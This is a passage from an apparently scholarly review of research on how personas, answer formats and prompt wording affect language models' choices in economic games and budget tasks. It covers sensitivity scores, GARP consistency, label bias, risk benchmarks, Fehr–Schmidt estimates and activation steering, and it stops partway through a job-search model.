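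With 280 tests, about 14 would be significant by chance even if personas had no effect. The researchers corrected the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 per cent. This correction makes the results more reliable than the earlier occupational results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where chance could have produced some of the weaker effects.

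Wang and colleagues report the scores as percentages. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and the number of tests in each group, which is known from the study's design.

| Comparisons with the baseline | Tests | Significant | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget tasks, all personas | 112 | 0 | 0% |
| Games, all personas | 280 | 100 | 35.7% |
| Games, occupational personas | 120 | 58 | 48.3% |
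| Games, demographic personas | 160 | 42 | 26.3% |
| Public goods game | 56 | 7 | 12.5% |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 56 | 29 | 51.8% |
| Dictator, ultimatum proposer and bomb risk together | 168 | 64 | 38.1% |

Demographic labels shifted about a quarter of the game decisions, although Chen and colleagues had found that the same labels made no detectable difference to GPT-3.5's choices in budget tasks. The difference may come from the task, since a persona has more room to influence how a model splits 100 dollars than how it divides points at awkward exchange rates. The newer models and higher temperatures used in the games could also explain it.

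Occupations shifted choices nearly twice as often as demographic labels did. Personas affected choices most for responders in the ultimatum game and least in the public goods game. The public goods result is a little surprising because the prompt mentioned a water cleaning project, which might have drawn out environmental views. If it did, those views rarely changed how much the model contributed.

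The scores don't show whether a persona made a model more or less generous. Wang and colleagues plot the individual shifts in charts, but their discussion of the results doesn't name the occupations that shifted each choice or the direction of the shifts. The chart axes give a rough idea of the sizes. They have marks at 10 dollars either side of zero for the dictator and the proposer, 20 dollars for the responder, 3 dollars for the public goods game and 20 boxes for the bomb risk game. Some of the shifts, or at least their margins of error, were probably about that large. The largest persona effects would then matter in practice, but the axes give little information about the typical effect.

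The results on risk are even less detailed. The discussion does not give a separate share of significant tests for the bomb risk game, but it must lie between 12.5 per cent for the public goods game and 51.8 per cent for ultimatum responders, which were the lowest and highest shares. Personas therefore changed how many boxes some models opened, but that is not enough to conclude that, for example, the fund manager persona took more risks than the legislator.

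### Answer format as a comparison

Wang and colleagues also had the models choose from a list of 21 options in the games, instead of typing any amount. This significantly changed 11 of the 20 decisions (55.0 per cent). They conclude that the models' choices are more sensitive to the answer format than to personas.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. The difference between 55.0 and 35.7 per cent has a p-value of 0.084, and with only 20 tests of the answer format, four fewer significant results would have removed it. The list also made some changes unavoidable, because the options in every game except the public goods game were multiples of 5 dollars or 5 boxes. GPT-4o's usual answer as a responder was 1 dollar, which was not on the list, so it had to switch to 0, 5 or something higher. Its acceptance threshold therefore changed mainly because the list left out its usual answer.

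Changing the answer format, which most researchers would regard as a formality, altered the models' choices about as often as assigning a persona did. Researchers who find a persona effect with one answer format should check that it also appears with another.

### Small shifts and steady models

A more basic problem with the sensitivity score is that a shift of a few cents adds as much to it as a shift of 20 dollars. The more a model's answers vary, the larger a shift must be to be significant, and the amount of variation differs greatly among the four models.

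GPT-4o as an ultimatum responder is the extreme case, because all 100 of its baseline answers were 1 dollar. If 94 runs under some persona still answered 1 dollar and six answered 2 dollars, the average would rise by only 6 cents, but the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.013, which counts as significant in this study. If those six runs answered 50 dollars instead, the average would rise by almost 3 dollars, but the p-value and the score would be the same.

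For each model, Wang and colleagues report the standard deviation of its baseline answers, averaged across the five decisions and expressed as a share of the range of possible answers. The estimates below use this figure to show how large a shift would have to be to count as significant in a game with a range of 100 dollars. They assume that answers vary as much with a persona as without one, and that they vary by the model's average amount.

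| Model | Average standard deviation | Smallest shift that would count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.030 | about 1.00 dollar |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | about 1.80 dollars |
| Qwen | 0.110 | about 3.70 dollars |
| Llama | 0.218 | about 7.40 dollars |

The corresponding standard deviation for people is 0.231, so only Llama varied about as much as a human group. A persona that raised gifts by 5 dollars would usually be significant for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Qwen but not for Llama. Many of the 100 significant results could therefore be trivial if most came from DeepSeek and GPT-4o, but if they came mainly from Llama, most would have to be effects of at least several dollars. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate sensitivity score for each model, so we can't tell from the overall figure of 35.7 per cent which is the case.

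In the budget tasks, the sensitivity score counts DeepSeek's gain of 0.001 the same way as Llama's loss of 0.212. Both changes occurred when the models received all 25 rounds in one prompt. The paper describes GPT-4o and DeepSeek as not substantially affected by this, yet the sensitivity score is 75 per cent, or six of eight tests. Four of the six are the large declines for Llama and Qwen. The other two are small improvements in the social task, from 0.994 to 1.000 for GPT-4o and from 0.999 to 1.000 for DeepSeek.

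Steady answers do not always lead to significant results, however, because a persona may not change them at all. DeepSeek's default contribution in the public goods game never varied, so even a slight but regular change under a persona would have been significant. Only seven of the 56 tests across all four models in that game were significant, so DeepSeek's average contribution must have stayed at or very near 10 dollars under at least half of the 14 personas.

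The correction for multiple tests also makes the scores harder to compare, because it is more lenient when many results in the same group are significant. An uncorrected p-value of 0.015 was low enough to pass in the games, where 100 of 280 tests passed, whereas a p-value of 0.001 would have failed in the budget tasks if it were the only low one. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast between pass rates of 35.7 per cent and zero, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

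Wang and colleagues also test whether differences between the scores are significant. They find p-values below 0.01 for the difference between occupations and demographic labels, and for the difference between ultimatum responders and the public goods game. These tests treat each comparison as independent evidence, but all 14 personas for a given model and game share the same 100 baseline answers. If those answers happened to be unusually high or low, several comparisons would be off together. The study also used only four models. The difference between occupations and demographic labels is probably real for these models, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests.

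### The job and the rest of the prompt

In the table, occupations changed choices more often than demographic labels did. The prompts for the two kinds of persona differed in more than their content, so this result doesn't show that a job carries stronger associations with money and fairness than age or sex does.

An occupational persona came with a list of duties, while a demographic one added only a word or short phrase. As in Mei and colleagues' experiment, the extra text could have shifted choices by itself. What the duties say may also have mattered. A model given an economist persona whose duties include economic analysis may be more likely to treat the dictator game as a textbook exercise than one given only the job title.

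The missing word "helpful" could also matter. In the games, the elderly persona was still a helpful assistant, but the journalist was not. A model that gives away 50 dollars because it is told to be helpful might give less as a journalist simply because that instruction is gone, and the difference would look like an effect of journalism. The missing word might also have shifted all six occupations in the same direction, which would help explain why so many of their tests were significant.

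Fairly cheap experiments could separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not run them. One condition could use the job title alone, as in "You are a helpful journalist assistant". Another could keep the helpful assistant persona and add a list of neutral facts the same length as the list of duties. A third could give the duties without naming the job.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 working paper that Wang summarizes, some of the same researchers later gave a model pairs of dictator game prompts that differed only in whether they called for a generous or a selfish stance. The model gave away very different amounts under the two stances. The researchers had a different purpose, but their comparison is cleaner because extra text cannot explain the difference. However, these prompts state the preference directly, so they test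 whether the model follows an instruction about generosity, not what it associates with a journalist.

Every test compares a persona with the baseline rather than with another persona. If the male and female personas both gave 5 dollars more than the helpful assistant did, that could add two significant results to the score even though the model treated men and women identically. Wang and colleagues cite work by Deng, Nagel, Yan and Zhang in which male and female personas could shift a model's answers in the same direction. Mei and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 demanded more from a proposer of either sex.

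The score therefore measures how often a persona moves a model away from its default behaviour. Testing whether a model distinguishes between kinds of people would require comparing personas with each other, such as the economist with the journalist or the child with the elderly person. The researchers could make these comparisons with the same 30,000 game decisions, but they do not report them.

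### Later versions and planned human experiments

The July and October 2025 versions of the paper contain the same persona results. Wang still listed it as a working paper in 2026.

In July 2026 the team registered two follow-up experiments with human subjects under the same title, to test whether changes in format affect people as they affect models. It planned to recruit 500 Americans by mid-September. In one experiment, 300 people would complete the budget tasks in one of three formats: all 25 rounds on one page, one round per page with a record of their earlier answers, or one round per page without that record. The format without a record is new and would help separate, at least for people, the benefit of seeing one question at a time from the benefit of seeing one's previous choices. In the other experiment, 200 people would play the games, either typing an amount or choosing from a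 list.

Neither experiment includes a human counterpart to the personas. The participants do answer demographic questions at the end, so the researchers could, for example, compare how older and younger people split the 100 dollars with how the elderly and young child personas do. This would be a rough check at best, because each answer format has about 100 participants, few or none of them children.

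## What an unchanged consistency score shows

With each persona, the 25 choices in a run fitted some utility function about as well as they did without a persona. The persona could still have changed which function fitted, and that function need not have been a sensible one. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that personas have no impact on a model's economic rationality.

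### Four choosers who all score 1

Suppose a chooser splits 100 points with another person. In Budget C, each point is worth 1 dollar to the chooser or 3 dollars to the other person. In Budget D, each point is worth 3 dollars to the chooser or 1 dollar to the other person. The table shows the payoffs in dollars for four very different choosers, with the chooser's own payoff first.

| Chooser | Utility function | Payoffs in Budget C | Payoffs in Budget D |
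|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | x₁ | (100, 0) | (300, 0) |
| Equalises payoffs | min(x₁, x₂) | (75, 75) | (75, 75) |
| Maximises the total | x₁ + x₂ | (0, 300) | (300, 0) |
| Splits the points 50:50 | √(x₁·x₂) | (50, 150) | (150, 50) |

None of them contradicts herself. The selfish chooser could have had (100, 0) in Budget D and took something better, while (300, 0) would have cost 300 points in Budget C. The equaliser ends up with the same payoffs twice. The total-maximiser could not have afforded either of her choices in the other budget, and nor could the 50:50 chooser, who would have needed about 167 points. Each of them maximises one function at any exchange rates, so each has a CCEI of 1 over 25 rounds as well as over two. (Afriat's theorem asks for a strictly increasing function, which the first two are not, but adding a tiny weight on the total payoff fixes that without changing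 these choices.)

The 50:50 chooser shows most clearly why a high CCEI need not mean good decisions. If each point pays her m dollars or the other person n dollars, and she keeps k of the 100 points, the product of the two payoffs is m·n·k·(100 − k). This is highest at k = 50 whatever m and n are, so she gets a perfect score because her choices always maximize that product. A model that ignored the exchange rates completely would make the same choices and get the same score.

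Each of the four choosers follows a function from the family that Chen and colleagues fitted to social choices, or a limiting case of it. If a persona turned the selfish chooser into the total-maximiser, her gift in Budget C would rise from nothing to 300 dollars, but her CCEI would stay the same.

Averaging also hides differences between runs. Researchers calculate a CCEI for each run and then take the mean, so an elderly persona that was selfish in half of its runs and an equaliser in the other half would still average 1. A mean of 1 therefore doesn't show that a persona gives a model one set of preferences. Testing the choices from several runs together would be a stricter and more informative check. Andrews proposes a similar check for wording, giving a model the same budget problem in several phrasings and counting any contradictions between its answers.

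Even within a run, tastes can change without producing a contradiction. Someone who keeps everything in Budget C and then splits the points 50:50 in Budget D has chosen (100, 0) and then (150, 50). The second bundle was not available in Budget C, so the pair passes. Over 25 rounds at random rates, the test would catch most large changes of this kind but might miss a slight drift. Andrews suggests that these tests may be stricter with more than two goods and many more budgets, which cost little to run on a model.

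### How large an effect the experiment could detect

GPT-4o and DeepSeek already had near-perfect scores, so no persona could have made them noticeably more consistent. Of the 112 comparisons, 56 involve these two models, and those 56 can only test whether personas make the models less consistent.

They test that fairly well, because the two models' scores vary so little that even the tiny changes under the single-prompt format were statistically significant. A persona that lowered either model's consistency by 0.02 would very probably have shown up.

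The evidence is less precise for the small models. Wang and colleagues planned their sample size around GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose scores are very steady, but Llama's vary more. Llama's social score fell by 0.032 when it chose from a list (p = 0.033), which implies a standard error of roughly 0.013 to 0.015. If its scores vary as much under personas, a persona would have to shift its mean by about 0.04 to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance in a single test. A lone effect would have to be about 0.06 to remain significant after correction for 112 tests. These figures are rough because the list may have made Llama's scores more variable than a persona would.

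Chen and colleagues found a gap of 0.031 between white and non-white human subjects. The experiment would probably have missed a difference of that size between Llama's personas.

A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove equality. To argue for equality, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which means choosing a margin, such as 0.01, and showing that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Wang and colleagues don't report one, but they could run it on their existing data.

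However, Llama's and Qwen's scores had room to rise or fall, and changes of format moved them by more than 0.2 in the worst cases. A persona effect of that size would have been statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these 14 personas did not seriously disrupt consistent choice in any of the four models, but much weaker evidence that they left the small models exactly as consistent as before.

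### Preferences and consistency on different tasks

Wang and colleagues measured preferences in the games and consistency in the budget tasks, so it is unclear whether any persona changed a model's preferences in the budget tasks, where its consistency held steady.

Perhaps the personas didn't change the models' budget choices, as seems to have been the case with GPT-3.5 Turbo and its demographic personas. Identical choices have identical scores, so the steady CCEI would then be trivial. The result would be much more interesting if the personas moved the models from one consistent pattern of choices to another. Fitting a utility function to each persona's budget choices would distinguish the two possibilities without new data.

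The persona prompts also differed, as only those in the games made the elderly persona a helpful assistant. Even a model with strong associations about age might act on them under one prompt but not the other.

In the risk version of the budget task, the instruction to maximise the payoff may also have overridden the persona. A model that follows this instruction literally may put every point on the asset with the better rate, regardless of its persona. Wang and colleagues ran a version without the instruction but didn't test the personas in it, so their results don't show whether the instruction suppressed differences between personas.

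The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because personas also had no detectable effect on consistency in the social task, which did not include that instruction.

### A contrary result

One experiment appears to show that roles can sharply reduce consistency. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist. The biotechnology role emphasised safety standards and ethical compliance. Across 100 runs of 25 rounds each, the average CCEI was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 for a basic agent with no specialism. Andrews cites the study as evidence that specialised roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP.

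Wen's figures don't justify that much confidence. Wen counts 99 GARP violations for the basic agent but only 88 for the biotechnology expert, which is supposed to be far less consistent. The same table gives the GPT model from Chen and colleagues' study three violations and an average CCEI of 0.873. Three failing runs out of 100 could not have pulled the average below 0.97, and Chen and colleagues reported averages of at least 0.997 on the standard task.

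A score of 0.127 is also suspiciously low. Random choosers average 0.72, and an agent can do much worse only by systematically favouring the bad rates. For example, a chooser who put every point where it bought least would end up with (100, 0) in Budget C and (0, 100) in Budget D. She could have bought each bundle with only 33 points in the other budget, so her CCEI would be 0.33. The most likely explanation for Wen's result is that the agents, or the analysis, confused prices with exchange rates. A role might conceivably cause that confusion, but we can't establish that from Wen's figures.

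### Labels, order and irrelevant options

GARP does not test whether a model would choose differently if the same options appeared in another order. In Wang and colleagues' budget tasks, the chooser's own account or Asset A always comes first. A model that favours the first option would look like one that values that account or asset more, and its CCEI would not necessarily fall.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested for such habits in twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The models had no persona and could not reason before answering. They chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with one token, usually A or B. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the raw score for each label directly. For the other five, they mostly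 estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

The models handled the economic content of the choice very well. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability every time. Their rankings of three portfolios were also nearly always transitive: if a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, it also preferred the first to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rankings were transitive in 86 per cent of cases, and every other model's were in at least 95 per cent.

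The models did badly on changes that should not affect their choices. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Scores ranged from 0 for a model that always picked the same label to 1 for a model that picked each label half the time. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.000, while Llama 3.1 8B did best with 0.836.

As Buchanan and Foster point out, this bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical. It could matter when they are only close. In the other tests, the researchers corrected for it by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging, so the high transitivity scores were measured with the bias removed. A model's choices are less coherent when someone asks each question only once, in one order.

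Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|)),

which is 1 when the odds stay the same. The average was 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.301 for GPT-4o and 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4. A score of 0.301 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 5.6.

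Models that respond more strongly to a portfolio's value tend to do worse on this score. Buchanan and Foster estimate the strength of that response from each model's raw scores, a quantity related to the decision precision that researchers estimate in social dilemmas. Among the seven models with public weights, the ranking on this measure is the reverse of the ranking on independence, with only Gemma 2 out of place. Llama 3.1 8B may look resistant to irrelevant options partly because it barely distinguishes between portfolios. The models do fail the independence test, but the differences between them are difficult to interpret.

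Buchanan and Foster then trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one to be almost neutral towards risk and the other to be clearly averse to it. On new portfolios, each version's estimated risk aversion closely matched its target. Both versions still ranked the better portfolio first in every dominance test, and their transitivity scores were 1.000 and 0.958. Giving the model different preferences therefore barely changed these measures of rationality, much as one would expect from the table of four choosers.

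An experimenter could test personas in the same way, by running each one with the accounts in both orders and checking whether the persona makes the model more likely to choose whichever account is listed first.

### Stability and simple rules in newer models

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) find that newer models' choices are generally steadier. They call a model stable if small changes in wording or format don't affect its choices, and consistent if larger changes, such as who benefits or what is at stake, don't affect them either. Neither term refers to GARP.

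In the basic task, a model chooses between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers estimate the sure amount at which the model switches. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5 tokens in this design. For OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. Over the same generations, the models' answers became less sensitive to the order of the options and the format of the reply.

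Mikaelson and colleagues argue that both trends arise because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models usually calculated it too, but more often chose differently because of details in the scenario. The researchers used two other language models to classify the explanations given with the choices. Among GPT answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 per cent with GPT-4o to 93 per cent with GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but the change is large.

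A model can also be stable without maximising expected value. In some scenarios, a bad outcome would automatically close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank. Choices in these scenarios departed from expected value but hardly changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, apparently because the model had settled on one rule. The 50:50 chooser also gets her perfect score by following one rule.

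Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newer models. Its switching point moved by as much as 1.46 tokens depending on how the researchers presented the options, while the other three leading models in that comparison barely moved. The paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four in one sentence, but its figures measure spread, so higher numbers mean less stability. Opus 5 was also more cautious in realistic scenarios, where it mentioned matters such as a pension fund's duty to retired teachers in its explanations. Some of its inconsistency may therefore be a sensible response to context, and Mikaelson and colleagues say that consistency across contexts may not be desirable.

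The study has no personas, but in a similar variation, the researchers told a model that it was choosing for itself, for a human or for another AI system. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 tokens in all three cases. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a human, so it was much more cautious when choosing for a person.

If GPT-5.6 Sol responds to a persona as it does to a beneficiary, it might do the same arithmetic for an elderly decision maker's gamble as for anyone else's. Its consistency score would then stay the same because the persona had no effect on its choices. This may depend on the size of the payoff, however. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk when the expected payoff was 10 dollars, but at 10 million dollars it would accept a sure amount about 8 per cent below the expected value.

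### Personas and reasoning accuracy

A persona could also make a model reason worse while leaving its choices consistent, and a GARP test would not necessarily detect this. For example, a model that always treats a 50 per cent chance as a 70 per cent chance will invest badly, but its choices can still satisfy GARP perfectly.

Early evidence suggested that personas could seriously impair a model's reasoning. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta et al., 2024) tested four language models with 19 demographic personas on 24 sets of reasoning questions. With GPT-3.5, 80 per cent of the personas showed bias, and accuracy on some sets fell by more than 70 per cent. The models rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly, but made mistakes in line with those stereotypes when they adopted a persona. GPT-4 Turbo was the least affected, but 42 per cent of personas still showed bias. All of these models are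 now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the effect in current ones.

A more recent paper, *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), examines how well language models build predictive models from data on risk preferences, and whether a professional role in the prompt makes a difference. In one procedure, the language model wrote a program for each of 100 samples. With a neutral prompt, 72 programs estimated their parameters numerically, and 36 of those used the full sample. When the prompt assigned the role of a data scientist, 99 programs estimated their parameters numerically, and 72 of those used the full sample.

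The role clearly changed how the model worked but hardly affected how well the predictions fitted. The measure of fit stayed between 0.985 and 0.994 under all five prompts, including those with no professional role. Scores this close to the top of the scale had little room to rise even if a role helped, and the same is true of GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's scores in the budget tasks.

The paper also measures restrictiveness, meaning how far a method rules out patterns that the data might have shown. The data-scientist prompts made the program-writing procedure less restrictive, so it could have fitted a wider range of data, including patterns that no sensible theory predicts. Measuring fit alone would not have revealed that change. The result is reassuring about one expert role on one technical task, but a young child or elderly persona might affect a current model's arithmetic differently.

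## Detailed resident profiles in the dictator game

Wang and colleagues found that occupational personas changed nearly half of the game decisions they tested. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used much longer personas, each describing a fictional American resident, and found that they made little difference in all but one model. Rewording the task usually changed the models' offers more than the personas did.

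### A dictator game and a control

Cook and colleagues, most of whom work in the Federal Reserve System, used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight have between 7 and 27 billion parameters: three from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3 and AllenAI's OLMo 2. The other two, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, are much larger, and the researchers left them out of several exercises, including the persona test.

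Their dictator game resembles an ultimatum game in that Player A offers Player B a share p of a pot, and B accepts or rejects it. But if B rejects the offer, A keeps the whole pot. B can't punish a low offer, so a selfish A offers nothing.

In the control, called the pie game, A divides the pot between two accounts and B chooses which one to take. B will presumably take the larger, so even a selfish A should split the pot equally. All eight smaller models offered roughly half, but this is weak evidence that they responded to the rules, because a model that halves everything would do the same. Gemma 3 evidently did respond to the rules, since it offered nothing in the dictator game and about half in the pie game.

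The models' explanations suggest that some of them still misread the dictator game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent partly by saying that people commonly accept such offers. Gemma 3 justified a minimal offer by saying that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing. Neither reason applies in this game, because the player making the offer keeps everything if it is rejected. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore come from mistakenly treating rejection as a risk.

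### Player or adviser

The researchers worded the dictator game in three ways. In one, the model advised Player A. In another, it divided the pot with the user. In the third, the prompt described Players A and B and then added, "You are Player A." The table gives the average offers their regression implies, as percentages of the pot, for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale. The size of the pot hardly affected these percentages.

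| Model | Adviser | Dividing with the user | "You are Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
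| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models offered almost nothing as advisers but about half as Player A. Cook and colleagues conclude that the role a model plays may strongly influence its behaviour. But the adviser prompt also includes a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, while the other two prompts give no objective. A model that follows instructions should therefore offer nothing as an adviser, regardless of what it would offer when playing for itself.

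The two player prompts, which many experimenters would have treated as interchangeable, make a cleaner comparison. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16 per cent to the user but 44 per cent to Player B, while Maverick offered 20 per cent to the user and almost nothing to Player B.

### Fehr–Schmidt preferences

To turn offers into preferences, Cook and colleagues used a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. With the pot set to 1, the value of offering p is

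v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share that Player A keeps. The weight α measures how much A dislikes being ahead, and β measures how much A dislikes being behind. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0. Raising an offer by one percentage point lowers A's share by one point and, below an even split, narrows the gap between the players by two. A therefore does best by offering half if α is above ½ and nothing if α is below ½.

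Real offers vary, so the researchers added random noise to each option's value. The probability of offering p is then

exp(v(p)/λ) / Σᵢ exp(v(i)/λ),

where the sum runs over offers in steps of a tenth. The noise parameter λ works like a language model's temperature, so a larger λ makes the offers more random.

Cook and colleagues report the logarithms of their estimates. Converted back, α is 0.17 for Maverick and ranges from 1.5 (Phi 4) to 3.7 (OLMo 2) for the other models. β ranges from 1.1 to 3.3, and λ from 0.25 to 0.38. Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers never varied. The researchers conclude that every model except Maverick dislikes inequality notably more than people do.

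The offers can't support a comparison of sizes, however. The share A keeps is itself determined by the gap between the players, so the value function can be rewritten as

v(p) = ½ − (α − ½)·max(1 − 2p, 0) − (β + ½)·max(2p − 1, 0).

The predicted offers depend only on two ratios, (α − ½)/λ and (β + ½)/λ, so the offers can't determine all three parameters. Phi 4's estimates are 1.48 for α, 1.82 for β and 0.31 for λ, but values of 0.75, 0.09 and 0.08 predict almost exactly the same offers. For most of these models, the data show that α is above ½, but not how far above.

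The human benchmark has problems too. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, combined 85 estimates from 26 articles and found average weights of 0.29 on being ahead and 0.43 on being behind. Their larger update, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), put the averages at 0.33 and 0.47. Cook and colleagues quote human values equivalent to 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. But Nunnari and Pozzi use α for being behind and β for being ahead, the reverse of Cook and colleagues, so 0.42 is people's dislike of being behind, and 0.49 doesn't match either of Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for being ahead.

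The raw offers are better evidence that these models are more generous than people. Human dictators give away about 28 per cent on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the models in the table offered close to half as Player A, and Einwiller and colleagues found that offers from most of the eight other models they tested also centred on an even split.

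Cook and colleagues also call the models' preferences consistent, because the percentage they offered didn't depend on the size of the pot. This is a much weaker test than GARP, since a model that always offers the same percentage passes it, whatever that percentage is.

### Sixty residents

The personas came from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), a dataset of fictional people whose traits follow US census statistics. NVIDIA used a statistical model to draw combinations of traits such as age, education, occupation and location, then had language models write a biography from each combination. Cook and colleagues sampled 60 of these personas. One is Kayla, a 54-year-old married secretary from Dallas, Georgia, with a high school education. Her biography mentions Southern charm, meticulous office management and an occasional competitive streak, but not how she feels about sharing money.

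The researchers also scored each persona's risk tolerance from its text, so an entrepreneur might score higher than a librarian. They varied the wording of the instruction to adopt the persona and put the profile in either the system message or the user's message. In their printed example, the system message still begins by assigning the model the role of a helpful assistant.

They then measured how much of the variation in a model's offers depended on its persona, using R², the share of the variation that a regression accounts for. The first column below comes from a regression on about 25,000 offers per model, with a separate effect for each persona and a term for the profile's position. The other columns come from regressions on traits such as age, sex, education and risk score, with about 4,750 offers per position.

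| Model | Persona effects | Traits, profile in system message | Traits, profile in user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.648 | 0.703 | 0.499 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Phi 4 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
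| Mistral Small 3.1 | not reported | 0.032 | 0.051 |

Gemma 3 is the clear exception. It offered nothing without a persona and more with one, though often still less than other models. It was more likely to make selfish offers when the profile included a degree in business, education or a technical subject. Changing the profile's position shifted its average offer by about 18 percentage points, compared with 3 points or less for the other models.

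In those other models, a persona mostly changed the explanation for the offer. As Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45 per cent and cited an accountant's respect for fairness and balance. Its other stated reason was to give the other player a reason to accept, which again treats a harmless rejection as a risk.

The trait regressions can't show which part of a profile mattered. They have no term for occupation, so they can't distinguish secretaries from accountants. The estimates for "young" and "never married" are identical to three decimal places in every model, which suggests that the same profiles had both labels.

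### Disguising the task

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as an ordinary commercial decision. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs match those of the dictator game, so a selfish trader would offer no discount. Other versions involved a landlord who could cut a tenant's rent and a traveller selling leftover yen.

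The disguises had large effects, but they did not always make the models more selfish. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount in the currency versions. Phi 4 gave away about half the pot in the plain game, but cut the rent by only about 16 per cent in one landlord version and 6 per cent in another. It still gave a discount of about half on the yen. Gemma 3's offers rose from nothing to about 13 per cent in the landlord versions.

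Part of the effect may come from the adviser role, because in most of the disguised prompts the model advises someone else. Scout already offered almost nothing as an adviser in the plain game, so the disguise could hardly lower its offers further. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are better evidence of the disguise's own effect, since they offered about half in the plain game even as advisers.

The researchers suggest that the disguises work by increasing social distance and by steering the model away from academic studies of the game. The yen version gives little support to the first idea, because selling to a best friend instead of an acquaintance made no significant difference. A simpler explanation is that the disguise keeps the arithmetic but removes most of the question about sharing, since a trader who refuses a pointless discount isn't being mean to anyone.

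### Control vectors

A control vector changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". The difference in activations between the two gives a direction, Δ. During a new task, the researchers replaced each activation h with

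h + s·Δ.

A positive s pushes the model towards self-interest and a negative s towards fairness.

Vectors built from the currency-trading game also changed offers in the plain dictator game. High values of s moved offers towards zero, and negative values moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made fairer offers at an extreme value of s.

Cook and colleagues show these shifts in charts but don't give averages. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a similar method on Qwen 2.5-7B and raised its average gift from 15 to as much as 55 dollars out of 100. Steering in the opposite direction had a weaker and less regular effect, and beyond a certain strength it increased the gift again. Very strong steering made the answers less coherent.

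The comparison with personas is not quite fair, because the vectors came from prompts that state a preference, while Kayla's profile only describes her. Cook and colleagues don't report how prompting with the words "fair and equitable agent", without the vectors, would change dictator offers. Without that condition, it's unclear how much of the vectors' advantage comes from intervening inside the model and how much from targeting fairness directly.

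### Searching for a job

The last task tests patience. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit b and one wage offer w a day. If it accepts, it earns w every day from then on, and if it refuses, it collects b and waits for another offer. There is also a fixed chance each day that the worker dies. With a discount factor δ, which is the value today of a dollar tomorrow, the worker should accept when

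w/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δ·E[V(w′)],

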